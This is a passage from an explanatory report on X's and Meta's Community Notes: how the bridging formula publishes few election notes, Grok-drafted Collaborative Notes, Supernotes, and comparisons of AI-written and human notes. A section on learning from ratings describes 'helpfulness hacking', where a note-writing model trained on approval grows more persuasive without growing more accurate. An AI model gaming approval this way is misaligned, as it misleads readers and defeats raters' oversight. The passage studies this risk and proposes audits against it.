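| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation became Helpful. Raters with different viewpoints have little to disagree about on these notes, because hardly anyone sides with scammers.

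Lack of interest probably doesn't explain the election results, since political posts attracted 76.6% of all ratings. Election notes may be worse on average, because partisans write many of them. The study compared publication rates and did not check each note's accuracy, so it doesn't show how many of the unpublished notes deserved to appear. But the formula would produce a gap even if election notes were as accurate as the others, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reasonably describe the result as a consequence of the design.

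Renée DiResta, who has studied rumours over several US elections, ran into this problem as a note writer. DiResta built an AI writer for the 2026 midterms and approves each of its notes before volunteers see it. One note addressed a false claim that the Texas politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution. Elon Musk, who owns X, had helped to spread the claim, and note writers had proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts. When DiResta checked, about 2% of those notes had Helpful status. The AI writer's note had five ratings.

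An earlier rumour was that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. It began with a screenshot of the Associated Press website, taken while the agency was updating its totals. The agency, the state's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the allegation, and fact-checkers soon wrote about it. People and AI writers proposed notes, but none passed.

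DiResta also found that raters often rejected notes that went beyond a narrow correction, for example by adding research on how rare voter fraud is. The bot now writes about health as well, partly to keep up its share of Helpful notes. Its notes on harmless questions such as the causes of body odour do well, but those explaining that COVID vaccines are safe or that ivermectin does not cure cancer get a hostile reception. These examples come only from DiResta, who may remember the failures best. Still, they concern well-documented facts, so it is harder to blame the rejections on weak evidence.

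Notes in smaller languages can also go unpublished because too few people rate them. The Institute for Democracy and Civil Society (2025) counted 35,508 German-language notes. X had published 2,228 of them (6%), with a median delay of 19 hours. The Institute blames low participation as well as the need for agreement between political camps. For Greek, Andreou and Sirivianos found that X published 7.76% of notes, compared with 10.85% worldwide. When they adjusted for the number of ratings per note, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%. Greek notes apparently need more raters rather than a different formula, whereas extra raters would do little for a note on a disputed election.

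### The Oversight Board's opinion

Meta based its system on X's published code, so it probably shares many of these limits. In November 2025 the Oversight Board agreed to advise Meta on which countries to leave out when expanding Community Notes beyond the United States. Its opinion neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion. The board had only limited figures from Meta, most of them confidential, and relied mainly on research about X. It acknowledged that the two companies' platforms differ in size, in their users and in how posts spread.

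The board thought notes could support free expression because they add information and leave the post up. It doubted they could do much about harmful misinformation, because few notes appear and those that do appear late. Meta had reported in September 2025 that it published about 6% of proposed notes. On X, one study found that notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the original post, and another found an average of 26 hours. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a median of about 15 hours for early 2025, which is lower partly because a few very late notes raise an average much more than a median. Even a 15-hour delay is slow during a riot. The board cited an analysis of five accounts that spread false information during the 2024 unrest in Southport, England. One of the 1,060 posts they shared at the height of the unrest received a note.

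Notes require many raters who can take part safely and whose disagreements resemble the ones the software has learned. The board therefore recommended that Meta initially leave out countries with repressive governments and weak civil societies, and those with persistent obstacles to internet access. It advised against introducing notes during a crisis or a long conflict, and urged caution before elections and in places where politics, religion, language and caste divide people in overlapping ways. It also warned that organised groups might try to influence which notes appear.

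Experts told the board that nothing technical prevents a bridging algorithm from handling several kinds of disagreement at once. Deciding how many of those divisions a note must bridge would be harder. If a note had to win over both sides of every division, even fewer notes would appear.

Meta said in its reply, *Community Notes PAO* (2026), that it was "implementing in part" the board's recommendation on how to weigh these risks. It promised to consider the board's criteria and to keep the board informed, but gave no list of countries it would leave out. Three months later it began its tests in Latin America.

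### A fast lane for professionals

European fact-checkers took the opinion as support for combining notes with professional work. Their network, EFCSN (2026), called for such a hybrid system, and Mündges set out what it might include. The most ambitious idea is to show notes by certified fact-checkers without waiting for the vote. Mündges argues that "facts do not require a consensus vote to be accurate" and that the present system lets partisans block facts from appearing.

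This argument is strong for cases like the Los Angeles count, where good evidence was available in time to matter. A fast lane for fact-checkers would also remove most of the delay. In its comment to the Oversight Board, the network suggested several versions: approving fact-checkers' notes automatically, giving their votes more weight, or approving a note once other fact-checkers had cross-checked it.

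The effect of giving a fact-checker's rating extra weight depends on the viewpoint the formula assigns to the fact-checker. The hospital note with the accusation had a score of 0.20. Suppose a fact-checker also rates it "helpful", and this rating counts five times. If the fact-checker's viewpoint is zero, the score rises to 0.41 and the note passes, although both raters from the − side rejected it. If the fact-checker's viewpoint is +1, the same as the supporters', the score stays at 0.20.

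People disagree about whether fact-checkers are neutral. Wojcik and colleagues cite a US survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favoured one side. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, left-leaning contributors wrote 60.3% of the American notes that cited professional fact-checks. A platform that declared fact-checkers neutral would overrule many of the people whose agreement the system is supposed to win.

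Defenders of the vote say this agreement makes notes credible. The R Street Institute says consensus among people with different perspectives is a sign that a note is good and neutral. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) agree in *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*, but say the features that make the system credible also limit it on polarising and harmful content.

Twitter's own surveys offer some support for the defence. In December 2021, its researchers compared notes chosen by the bridging formula with notes chosen by simpler methods, including the old 84% rule. Republicans rated the bridging notes about 10 percentage points more helpful, and Democrats about 3 points. People who saw the bridging notes were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. The researchers used this survey to pick their algorithm,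 so the results may overstate how well it works. In a new survey the following April, with a lower threshold for including notes, the reduction was 26%.

These results show that bridging picks better notes from what volunteers write, but not that readers trust a note because raters with opposing views approved it. Part of the trust may come from the note's explanation, which a fact-checker's note would also contain. Miller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted notes tailored to a post more than generic warning flags.

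Notes that cite professional evidence can also win support from raters with opposing views. In the United States, notes citing a professional fact-check became Helpful 21.3% of the time, well above the average, and 26.9% of the time when the author leaned right. Fact-checkers may be covering the clearer claims, which would make these notes easier to approve. But raters evidently don't routinely reject professional work, at least when another volunteer cites it.

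A fast lane for notes approved by fact-checkers would probably do the least damage if readers could see which notes had come through it. Otherwise, readers who distrust fact-checkers could no longer assume that people with similar views had approved a note, and might come to doubt all notes. A platform could test this by showing the same note to two groups of readers, telling one that fact-checkers had approved it and the other that people who usually disagree had approved it.

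## What happens when people suggest changes and the model rewrites

A volunteer who rates an ordinary note on X can call it helpful or unhelpful and tick a reason, but can't edit it. If a note on the hospital clip has the right figure but a poor source, someone has to write a second note and hope that enough people rate it. In February 2026 X began testing Collaborative Notes, in which an AI model drafts a note, volunteers suggest changes and the model rewrites it. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, confirmed in Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) that the model is Grok. Rewriting seems to make these notes somewhat better, but X publishes very few of them.

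### From request to new version

At launch, only top writers could start the process. Top writers are volunteers whose Helpful notes outnumber their Not Helpful notes by at least ten and whose hit rate is at least 4%. Miller and colleagues found that only 3.5% of the people who wrote notes in June 2026 qualified.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) describes how Grok responds to a request. Grok reads the post, the replies, any pictures or video and any existing notes, then writes a draft. Automatic checks block drafts that are not in English, look like spam, have an unusual style or are flagged as inaccurate by another model. If a draft fails, the software tries again, up to ten times.

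Volunteers rate the draft in the usual way and can also suggest changes in their own words. *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes* (2026) reports that, at launch, a person needed a "writing impact" of at least 2 to suggest changes. This score reflects how often other users have found that person's notes helpful.

The bridging algorithm can score a version once it has five ratings from volunteers, and their ratings determine whether the version appears. Grok, which controls the wording, then assesses whether the story has changed, which suggestions to use and whether the new text would differ enough to be worth publishing. It replaces a Not Helpful version fairly readily, but changes a Helpful one only if the note is inaccurate or the case for changing it is very strong. People who made suggestions receive a message saying whether Grok used their suggestions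 and why.

Grok can correct a collaborative note after publication, which nobody can do with an ordinary note. But X treats every version as a new note, so the corrected version starts with no ratings.

### What people asked for

De and colleagues collected every collaborative note up to 5 May 2026. The notes had 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts and received 211,850 ratings and suggestions, of which about one in twenty were suggestions. Two researchers developed categories from a sample of suggestions, and GPT-5.5 sorted the rest. On 100 new suggestions, its agreement with the two researchers, measured by kappa, was 0.78 and 0.85.

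The largest group of suggestions, 40.1%, challenged a claim in the draft. One volunteer wrote that a speaker had talked about Israel in the full clip, and that the explanation in the note was a later excuse. Another 21.4% were about the rules of Community Notes or whether the post needed a note, and 15.7% asked for more context. Criticism of sources made up 7.3%, personal opinions and insults 6.7%, objections to AI-written notes 4.8%, and requests about wording or layout 4.1%.

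The researchers had a Grok model compare each version with the next, using the same instructions that X uses, to find out which suggestions Grok had adopted. Of the 7,004 suggestions in this comparison, Grok at least partly adopted 37.7% of those criticising sources and 31.3% of those about wording, but only 1.2% of the value judgements and 4% of the objections to AI.

Most of this is sensible, because the model can act on a complaint that Wikipedia is an unreliable source but not on an insult. The objections to AI are different. "Delete the note" and "Note not needed" are clear, but no rewrite can satisfy them. A volunteer who thinks a post should have no note has to use the rating to say so.

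Almost half of the suggestions, 48.8%, contained neither a link nor a checkable detail, and only about 13% had a link. If someone writes that a figure is wrong without giving a reason, Grok has to research the objection itself or ignore it. The adoption rates don't measure how often Grok was right to adopt or reject a suggestion, since it can adopt false corrections as well as true ones.

The people giving this feedback had cast an average of 936 ratings on X, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes over the same period. The feedback group was also more politically divided, and 83.3% of its members had already earned the right to write notes.

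### Whether the new versions were better

On average, the last version of a note had a significantly higher helpfulness score than the first. The highest-scoring version also beat the first, but this is weaker evidence, because the highest of several uncertain scores will usually exceed the first even if the note hasn't improved. Few notes improved steadily, and scores tended to rise and fall between versions. Notes with seven or more versions gained more overall than those with two or three.

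Some of the gain may have come from chance. Suppose all first drafts deserve a score of 0.15, but luck with the raters gives half of them 0.05 and the other half 0.25. If the system rewrites the low-scoring drafts and new raters give them 0.15 on average, the notes appear to have gained 0.10 even if the rewriting did nothing. De and colleagues found that notes with low scores gained far more than others, which they attribute to having more room to improve. That may be right, but chance would produce the same pattern. X could separate the two explanations by having new raters score some unchanged drafts.

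A comparison of individual rewrites is more convincing because it takes the starting score into account. When Grok adopted a challenge to a claim, the score rose by 0.085 more than in rewrites without one. That is about a fifth of the 0.40 a note needs to become Helpful. Adopted suggestions about wording and the rules of Community Notes came with similar gains. The gains from added context and criticism of sources were too small to distinguish from zero. Grok often adopted the criticism of sources, but perhaps few raters open the links.

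Scores also rose 0.037 more when the suggestion came from someone who had rated many collaborative notes, and 0.034 less when it came from someone at a political extreme.

These results cover only 285 rewrites, about 3% of the roughly 8,500 in the collection. The others had no adopted suggestion or lacked a score before or after the change. So fixing a disputed fact likely makes a note more acceptable to raters, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

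### Why so few are published

The table compares collaborative notes with notes that AI writers or people wrote alone during the same period. Someone who rated several versions of a collaborative note counts as one rater.

| | Became Helpful | Median number of raters | Mean number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | 1.8% | 5 | 25.7 |
| AI only | 14.1% | 12 | 33.1 |
| Human only | 9.0% | 23 | 75.6 |

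Revision can improve notes even if most of them still fail. A note whose score rises from 0.10 to 0.20 is better, but its score is still only half the threshold.

Counting each version separately also makes collaborative notes look worse. If Grok writes five versions for one post and the fifth becomes Helpful, the post has a published note but the success rate per version is 20%. Miller and colleagues left collaborative notes out of their June figures, noting that the feature can produce several notes per post. If the 1.8% refers to all 19,146 versions, about 345 of them became Helpful. Even if each was on a different post, only 3.3% of the posts would have a Helpful note, still far below the rates for other notes.

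A bigger problem is the shortage of ratings. A note generally needs about ten to become Helpful, and half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer across all their versions. Each rewrite makes the shortage worse. Among posts with at least two versions, 40.9% of the first version's raters also rated the second. The share fell to 30.5% by the third version and 21.7% by the fifth. If ten people rate the first draft of the hospital note, about four will rate the second and two the fifth, so each new version has to attract mostly new raters.

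New versions also arrive later, when fewer people may still be looking at the post. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* found that its AI writer's notes received fewer ratings partly because it submitted them later than people did. A fifth version could easily receive fewer ratings for the same reason. Measured from the first draft, the collaborative notes that reached a decision took longer to do so than other notes.

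De and colleagues suggest that some volunteers dislike working on AI-generated notes or find writing suggestions a burden. Dislike of AI can't be the whole explanation, because notes by AI writers also carry an AI label and still had more raters. A shortage of ratings can't be either, because AI-only notes had about half as many raters as human notes at the median but became Helpful more often.

The rest of the gap is probably due largely to which notes reach the volunteers. The Community Writer discards most posts and drafts before anyone rates them, whereas one top writer's request is enough to start a collaborative draft. The 14.1% therefore applies to notes that passed much heavier filtering.

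The Community Writer's rewrites show a similar pattern. When one of its notes has not become Helpful after one or three hours, it may write another. In June it drafted revisions for 35,993 posts but submitted them for only 1,363, because a separate model rejects revisions that add too little. The revision produced a Helpful note on 5.7% of those 1,363 posts, compared with 7.9% to 10.5% for first attempts in the four main feeds. The system only revises notes that have not become Helpful early on, so the lower rate doesn't mean that revising made the notes worse.

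Collaborative notes may also cover posts that interest fewer people. No one else, human or AI, had proposed a note on 76.5% of the 10,600 posts. Of the posts where X published a collaborative note, 65.9% had no other Helpful note. This adds a little coverage, at most about 230 posts in three months by the same calculation. By comparison, the Community Writer got Helpful notes on 946 posts in four weeks from its largest feed alone.

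De and colleagues propose carrying ratings over from one version to the next. If people who rated both versions liked the second one more, X could raise the older ratings of those who never returned by a similar amount. This would preserve many ratings, but it would work well only if those who return are typical. Someone who returns after being told that Grok used their suggestion will probably like the new version more than other people do. The researchers also suggest reminding earlier raters to return and making it clearer that suggestions are optional.

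### Merging notes that people wrote

In *Supernotes*, an earlier design by De, Baxter and colleagues (2024), people researched and wrote the notes, and the model's only role was to combine them.

One example is a post about President Biden promising to cancel medical debt if re-elected. Volunteers had proposed three notes, all stuck at Needs More Ratings. The first said the president had no power to do this and cited a Supreme Court ruling on student loans. The second said much the same, but more argumentatively. The third said the administration was planning to keep medical debt out of credit reports. The combined note, or Supernote, used the facts and links from the first and third and left out the argument.

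To write a Supernote, GPT-4o-mini produces 100 candidates from different selections of the existing notes. Software discards any candidate that contains opinion, runs over 280 characters or has a link that wasn't in the original notes. A simulated jury then rates the rest. Each juror represents a particular volunteer, and a neural network trained on 2.1 million real ratings predicts how that volunteer would rate each candidate. The bridging formula turns these predictions into a score, and the candidate with the highest score becomes the Supernote. On past posts, the simulated jury's top-scoring note was also the real volunteers' top-scoring note 70% of the time.

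The researchers then tested Supernotes for 100 posts with 42 paid participants, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Each participant compared the Supernote with the best existing note on 12 posts, without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. Supernotes had an average helpfulness score of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the existing notes.

Both averages are below 0.40, so a typical Supernote would still not have qualified for publication. The researchers had chosen only posts where the simulated jury gave the Supernote more than 0.40 and ranked it above the existing notes. The jury therefore correctly predicted which note people would prefer but overestimated how highly they would rate it. These scores may not carry over to X, because the participants had to rate every note they saw, while volunteers on X can choose which notes to rate.

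In a smaller test, 20 participants preferred the Supernote to a randomly chosen candidate 61.5% of the time. So merging notes and choosing carefully among the results both seem to help.

The ban on new links makes it harder for the model to invent a source, though it may still misstate what a source says. It also preserves people's judgement about which sources to use. *GitSearch* (2026), which searches the web for information missing from existing notes, used slightly less credible sources than a simplified version of Supernotes did. However, a merged note can repeat a mistake that the original notes share.

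Supernotes can only be written from existing notes. The test simulated writing each one an hour after the third volunteer note had appeared. This approach wouldn't help on the 76.5% of posts where the collaborative note was the only one, because a person or model would still have to write the first draft. But where volunteers have already written several notes, merging them looks like a better use of scarce ratings than asking people to judge successive rewrites.

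### Learning from ratings

Ratings can also change the model itself, so that it writes better first drafts of notes on other posts. Li, De and colleagues (2025) call this reinforcement learning from community feedback in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. Three of them worked on Community Notes at X.

The loop would begin with notes that volunteers have already rated. Developers use these to train one model to predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a new note, much like the simulated jury in Supernotes. A second model writes drafts. The first predicts each draft's ratings, and the bridging formula combines them into an expected helpfulness score. Developers then train the second model to write drafts more like those that score well. Volunteers rate its new notes, and those ratings become data for the next round.

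X already trains one of the models in its Community Writer on what people found helpful. Coleman has also described Collaborative Notes as a way for models to learn continuously from community feedback, according to Engadget, and said the suggestion loop could make sense for other AI writers if it works well.

Because the score measures approval, a model can raise it by doing better research or by writing more convincing notes, whether or not they are true. Li and colleagues call the second "helpfulness hacking".

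Suppose a model writes 100 notes, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Volunteers approve 40% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, so X publishes 37 notes, one of them wrong. Training then makes the notes more persuasive without making them more accurate. Volunteers now approve 50% of the right notes and 40% of the wrong ones, so X publishes 49 notes, four of them wrong. The share of published notes that are wrong has tripled, from about 3% to 8%, but someone who watched only the model's approval rate would see an improvement from 37% to 49%.

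Some evidence suggests that a model's rewrites could win people's approval without being accurate. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey of training methods, describes research in which models trained on human approval became more persuasive, and people accepted their wrong answers more often. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a study of notes about health, found that crowd evaluation often mistakes fluent writing for accuracy. Columbia Journalism Review, however, found that volunteers had rejected AI notes that got Donald Trump's presidency wrong. Almost any American reader could spot those errors, so a polished note that misreads a medical study would be a harder test.

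Li and colleagues also worry that models will settle on one bland, inoffensive style. The problem could extend to content, since a model that learned from the ratings of Renée DiResta's election notes would leave out accurate, useful research on voter fraud because raters disliked it.

Li and colleagues' main safeguard against misleading notes is to let only people rate them. This keeps a model from approving its own work, and a volunteer with specialist knowledge may catch an error that others miss. But helpfulness hacking works by fooling raters, so this safeguard doesn't solve it. Li and colleagues therefore also propose giving raters AI tools that check a note's claims. In one version, one AI argues against the note, looking for misused sources and contrary evidence, while another defends it, and the volunteer decides between them.

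Google DeepMind's test of side-by-side arguments suggests that a debate might protect volunteers from a persuasive bad note without helping them recognise a good one. A debate would also take longer to read than the note, and X already gets too few ratings.

To make notes less bland, Li and colleagues suggest rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research, as well as notes with high predicted scores. That might produce more varied notes, but original notes can still be false. They also suggest that models learn to verify sources automatically as they write, which addresses accuracy more directly. Developers could go further by having fact-checkers examine a random sample of each new model's notes, including ones that volunteers approved. If approval rose between versions but accuracy in the sample fell, developers would know not to release the new model.

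## Whether reviewed AI labels are better

Volunteers on X seem to find AI notes about as helpful as human notes, perhaps slightly more. Three field evaluations support this, although their headline figures appear to conflict. Nobody seems to have measured whether the AI notes that X publishes are more accurate than the human ones.

### Two comparisons with opposite results

The R Street Institute compared 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts with 392,451 notes by people, using X's public data from September 2025 to March 2026. It found that 18.0% of the AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9% of the human notes. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three of those months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. In their study, 13.07% of the AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 18.02% of the human notes.

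The two studies conflict mainly because they used different human notes. People can write notes on any post, including one that hardly anyone sees, whereas AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged. On the flagged posts in Li and Bakker's sample, human notes reached Helpful status about twice as often as human notes in general.

If AI and people write notes on different posts, their success rates can differ greatly even when their notes are equally good. Suppose 20% of notes on flagged posts and 5% of notes on other posts become Helpful, whoever writes them. AI writers work only on flagged posts, so their rate would be 20%. If people write a fifth of their notes on flagged posts, their rate would be 8%.

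R Street found that AI notes did better than human notes in every main topic, including politics, where 15.8% of AI notes became Helpful compared with 5.7% of human notes. So topics alone probably don't explain the gap. But posts on the same topic can have very different audiences, from a video watched by millions to a reply read by a dozen people, and comparing notes by topic doesn't account for that difference.

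Human writers can submit notes saying that a post is not misleading, but AI writers cannot. These notes made up 17.6% of human notes in R Street's data. Even if none of them became Helpful, excluding them would raise the share of human notes that became Helpful only to 10.9%. The human rate also changes over time. According to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk*, the share of notes that became Helpful peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and later fell as low as 8.2%, excluding notes that said no note was needed.

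Li and Bakker's comparison disadvantages the AI writer because the AI notes usually came later. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes were written before the AI note arrived. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22. Nearly half of the AI notes were on posts with no other note in the comparison. Notes on those posts averaged about 17 of the ratings Li and Bakker analysed, compared with about 44 on posts with both kinds of note.

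The result depends on which notes and ratings researchers count, as the table shows. The figures for decided notes in Li and Bakker's sample are calculated from their published rates.

| Data | What counts | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street | Helpful, out of all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| R Street | Helpful, out of decided notes | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Li and Bakker | Helpful, out of all notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
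| Li and Bakker | Helpful, out of decided notes | 92.1% | 81.4% |
| Li and Bakker | Helpful, out of notes with 30 or more ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Li and Bakker | Helpful, out of notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |
| Li and Bakker | Mean helpfulness score from the same raters | 0.21 | 0.18 |

### Counting only decided notes

R Street calls its second measure the verdict success rate:

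verdict success rate = Helpful / (Helpful + Not Helpful)

AI notes do better on this measure in both datasets. In Li and Bakker's sample, AI notes became Helpful less often, but volunteers also rejected them less often (1.12% compared with 4.13%).

R Street prefers this measure because it doesn't count a note as a failure when too few people have rated it. That is an advantage, but the measure leaves out about 80% of the AI notes and 87% of the human ones. It also favors cautious writers. A writer with 9 Helpful notes, 1 Not Helpful and 90 undecided scores 90%. A writer with 30 Helpful, 10 Not Helpful and 60 undecided scores 75%, despite giving readers more than three times as many Helpful notes. As with the hit rate, an AI writer can raise its score by deleting weak notes early.

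R Street counted 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings and weren't blocked for one-sided support. Using the measure, it projected that 6,193 of them would become Helpful if enough people rated them. This projection is probably far too high, because many notes remain undecided even with plenty of ratings. In Li and Bakker's sample, only 29.4% of AI notes with at least 50 ratings were Helpful. At that rate, about 2,070 of the 7,040 notes would become Helpful.

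The institute has a political interest in the result. Its report uses the success of AI notes to argue against European-style content rules and state AI laws, and for keeping the US law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Anyone can check its counts against X's public data, but choices that favour the AI writers, such as treating the verdict success rate as a measure of quality, warrant more caution.

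Results also depend on when researchers collect the data. R Street downloaded its data on 23 March 2026, when many of that month's notes were still receiving ratings. A quarter of the AI notes came from March, compared with 14% of the human notes, so waiting longer would probably have improved the AI writers' results more than the human writers'.

### The same raters and the same time

Li and Bakker tried several ways of making the comparison fairer. The gap in Helpful rates almost disappeared when they looked only at notes with at least 30 ratings, or only at AI and human notes written within an hour of each other. The second comparison included just 190 AI notes and 215 human notes, so a modest difference in either direction could easily go undetected.

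They also recalculated the helpfulness scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, which removes the advantage early notes get from having more raters. The AI notes scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18. After allowing for differences between posts, the gap was 0.019, which is statistically significant but only about a twentieth of the 0.40 that a note needs to become Helpful. Notes in this comparison averaged about eight ratings each, so scores were low for both groups and very few notes would have qualified for publication.

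The results were closer still when the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. Raters gave the two notes the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8%, and preferred the human note 13.2%. Excluding ties, they preferred the AI note 54.4% of the time.

The AI notes' small lead depends on how the comparisons are counted. Li and Bakker also compared the notes' official scores on X in 1,020 pairs, each with an AI note and a human note on the same post. The AI note scored higher in 52.3% of pairs, but some posts had many human notes and so contributed many pairs. When each post counted equally, the AI note scored higher only 46.4% of the time, and the average difference in score was almost zero.

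The comparison that looks best for AI uses all 108,169 ratings, from 42,521 people. AI notes had a higher average share of "helpful" ratings from every political group:

| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

However, volunteers choose which notes to rate, so some of this gap may come from differences in who saw and rated each note. When Li and Bakker adjusted for differences between individual notes and raters, the AI advantage was about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1 among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. A note needs support from both sides to be published, so extra approval from neutral and left-leaning raters may not be enough.

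None of these methods removes the effect of the AI label, which raters could always see. Some may have rated a note lower because a machine wrote it, and others may have trusted it more. The order in which each person read the notes is also unknown. Someone who learned the facts from an early human note might have found a later AI note easier to believe, or thought it redundant.

Li and Bakker built the AI writer they tested, and they had previously written a paper with members of X's Community Notes team, three of whom they thank for discussions. But they published their code and prompts, and they report the comparisons their writer lost. Their results come from one fairly small writer, and AI writers vary in how well they do. R Street found two AI accounts with verdict success rates of 31.6% and 46.2%, well below the human average, while the seven that wrote the most were all above 86%.

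### Results from the largest AI writer

X's team has a larger stake because it runs both Community Notes and the Community Writer. The June figures from Miller and colleagues (41% of proposed notes, 52% of Helpful notes and 22% of ratings) can be converted to relative rates.

The Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of Helpful notes. Its notes were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to become Helpful as those by everyone else, including other AI writers. Its notes received only 22% of ratings, so they produced about 3.8 times as many Helpful notes per rating. R Street found a similar gap for AI writers in general. There were 304 ratings for each Helpful note by an AI writer, compared with 908 for each one by a human writer.

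This efficiency helps volunteers, but it is weak evidence that the writing is better, because it comes partly from the Community Writer's filters and early deletions. Any writer can also improve its ratio by choosing easier subjects, as Renée DiResta's election bot did.

Miller and colleagues tried to allow for some of this. They counted only notes that had a decision, had enough ratings for a decision, or had been deleted, and they simulated the Community Writer's deletion rule for other writers. The Community Writer still had the highest Helpful rate, though its lead over other AI writers was only just statistically significant. They did not adjust for differences in the posts each writer worked on, which matter a great deal when comparing R Street with Li and Bakker.

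They recorded the notes' statuses on 30 June, the day after the period ended. A published note's status on X does not lock until two weeks after raters reach consensus, according to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*. Some late-June notes could therefore have gained or lost Helpful status afterwards.

The clearest benefit is coverage. Of the posts with a Helpful note in June, 42% had no human note. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note, liked it and decided not to write another. That may be true of some posts, but on others perhaps no volunteer would have written one anyway. Readers still got a note that volunteers approved, and without the AI some of those posts would have had no note.

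### What raters noticed

Li and Bakker compared the reasons volunteers ticked when rating AI and human notes on the same posts. Volunteers credited the notes with good sources in 58.2% of favourable or partly favourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 51.2% for human notes. They called the notes argumentative or biased in 15.4% of unfavourable or partly favourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 22.3% for human notes.

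Li and Bakker's AI writer cited Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for human writers. Human writers linked to X in 18.7% of their notes, and the AI did so in 4.2%. The AI's sources also scored slightly higher for factual reporting on a published list of media ratings, but the list covered only 58% of the AI's links and 38% of the human writers' links. The list doesn't rate most social media posts, though a link to the original post or video can be the best evidence that someone has quoted it misleadingly.

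The main complaint about AI notes was that they weren't needed. Raters gave this reason in 36.6% of unfavourable or partly favourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. R Street counted 277,282 such complaints about AI notes over seven months. If each rating took a minute and a half, as R Street estimates, volunteers spent about 6,900 hours rating AI notes they thought were unnecessary.

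Volunteers were about equally likely to call AI and human notes incorrect. In Li and Bakker's sample, 24.0% of critical ratings of AI notes called the note incorrect, compared with 22.6% for human notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In R Street's data, the figures were 31.9% and 31.6%. These percentages don't measure how many notes were wrong, and they leave out ratings that weren't critical. When all ratings in R Street's data are counted, the figures fall to about 10% for AI notes and 11% for human notes.

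### Helpfulness and accuracy

Even a complete count of "incorrect" ratings would only measure what volunteers believed. A rater may tick "incorrect" because the note contradicts something they already thought, and may miss an error in a subject they don't know. The same problem affects complaints about sources. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) lists notes that raters marked as having missing or unreliable sources even though the notes cited professional fact-checks.

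A helpfulness score would therefore not distinguish between several ways a note on the hospital clip from British television could go wrong. The note might give the correct 36% figure but not be rated helpful because one side disliked it. It might give an outdated figure from a reputable website and be rated helpful because nobody opened the link. Or it might be accurate and well sourced but appear under a post mocking the 90% claim, where readers didn't need it.

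The Oversight Board says community notes rest on the assumption that agreement among a diverse enough group "can reliably approximate accuracy". This assumption is reasonable when people on both sides have checked the links, but X's data don't record whether anyone opened them.

Some automated evaluations have the same weakness. *GitSearch* uses a language model to judge an AI note partly by whether its facts match those in a human note that volunteers found helpful. If the human note is wrong, an accurate AI note loses points for disagreeing with it. *Beyond the Crowd* avoids this by first checking whether a note represents its sources correctly and only then judging whether it is helpful. But another model does the judging, so the result still depends on that model's interpretation of the evidence.

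### The missing audit

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have independently audited the accuracy of published AI notes. An audit would take a random sample of the notes that X showed to everyone and have qualified people check each one against the evidence. There would be plenty to sample, since X had published nearly 61,000 Helpful notes by people and machines between when AI writers joined and May 2026, according to Indicator.

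A 2024 study found that 97% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines were accurate. It predates AI note writers, so it cannot show whether AI notes contain different mistakes from human-written notes.

The mistaken AI notes that CJR found suggest that volunteers catch at least some obvious errors, but the reporters chose their examples and did not calculate an error rate. The AI writer behind the mistaken note on the Boston protest had published 1,143 notes in less than three months, according to Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, so one famous mistake is weak evidence about the rest.

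Before the 2026 US midterms, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, carried out an outside check of how many X posts with false election claims had a note. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, in The Straits Times, reports that 93.1% of the posts NewsGuard examined had no note and only 13 had one. This is a serious failure of coverage, but the notes that were published could still be accurate.

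### How to test the review itself

An audit of published notes would measure their accuracy, but not how much the volunteers contributed to it. If 97% of published AI notes were right, the drafts might have been 97% right to begin with.

To find out whether review improves AI notes, researchers would need to compare the same drafts with and without it. They could save a random sample of AI notes at submission, before volunteers rate them or the AI writer can delete them. Experts would then check every note in the sample, including those that volunteers later rejected or never decided on. The experts could do this in private, so the study would not require showing wrong notes to readers.

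The experts should not know who wrote a note, how volunteers rated it or whether X published it. They should also reach their own verdict on the post before reading the note, to limit over-reliance on it. Two experts could judge each note independently, with a third settling disagreements. They would need to record separately whether the facts were right, whether the sources supported them and whether the post needed a note at all. For breaking news, they should also record what evidence was available when the AI wrote the note, so that a reasonable statement that later proved wrong isn't mistaken for carelessness.

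Suppose experts check a sample of 1,000 notes and find 100 wrong, while volunteers' ratings give 180 of the 1,000 the status "Helpful". The table, whose numbers are all invented, compares three ways of choosing 180 notes to publish.

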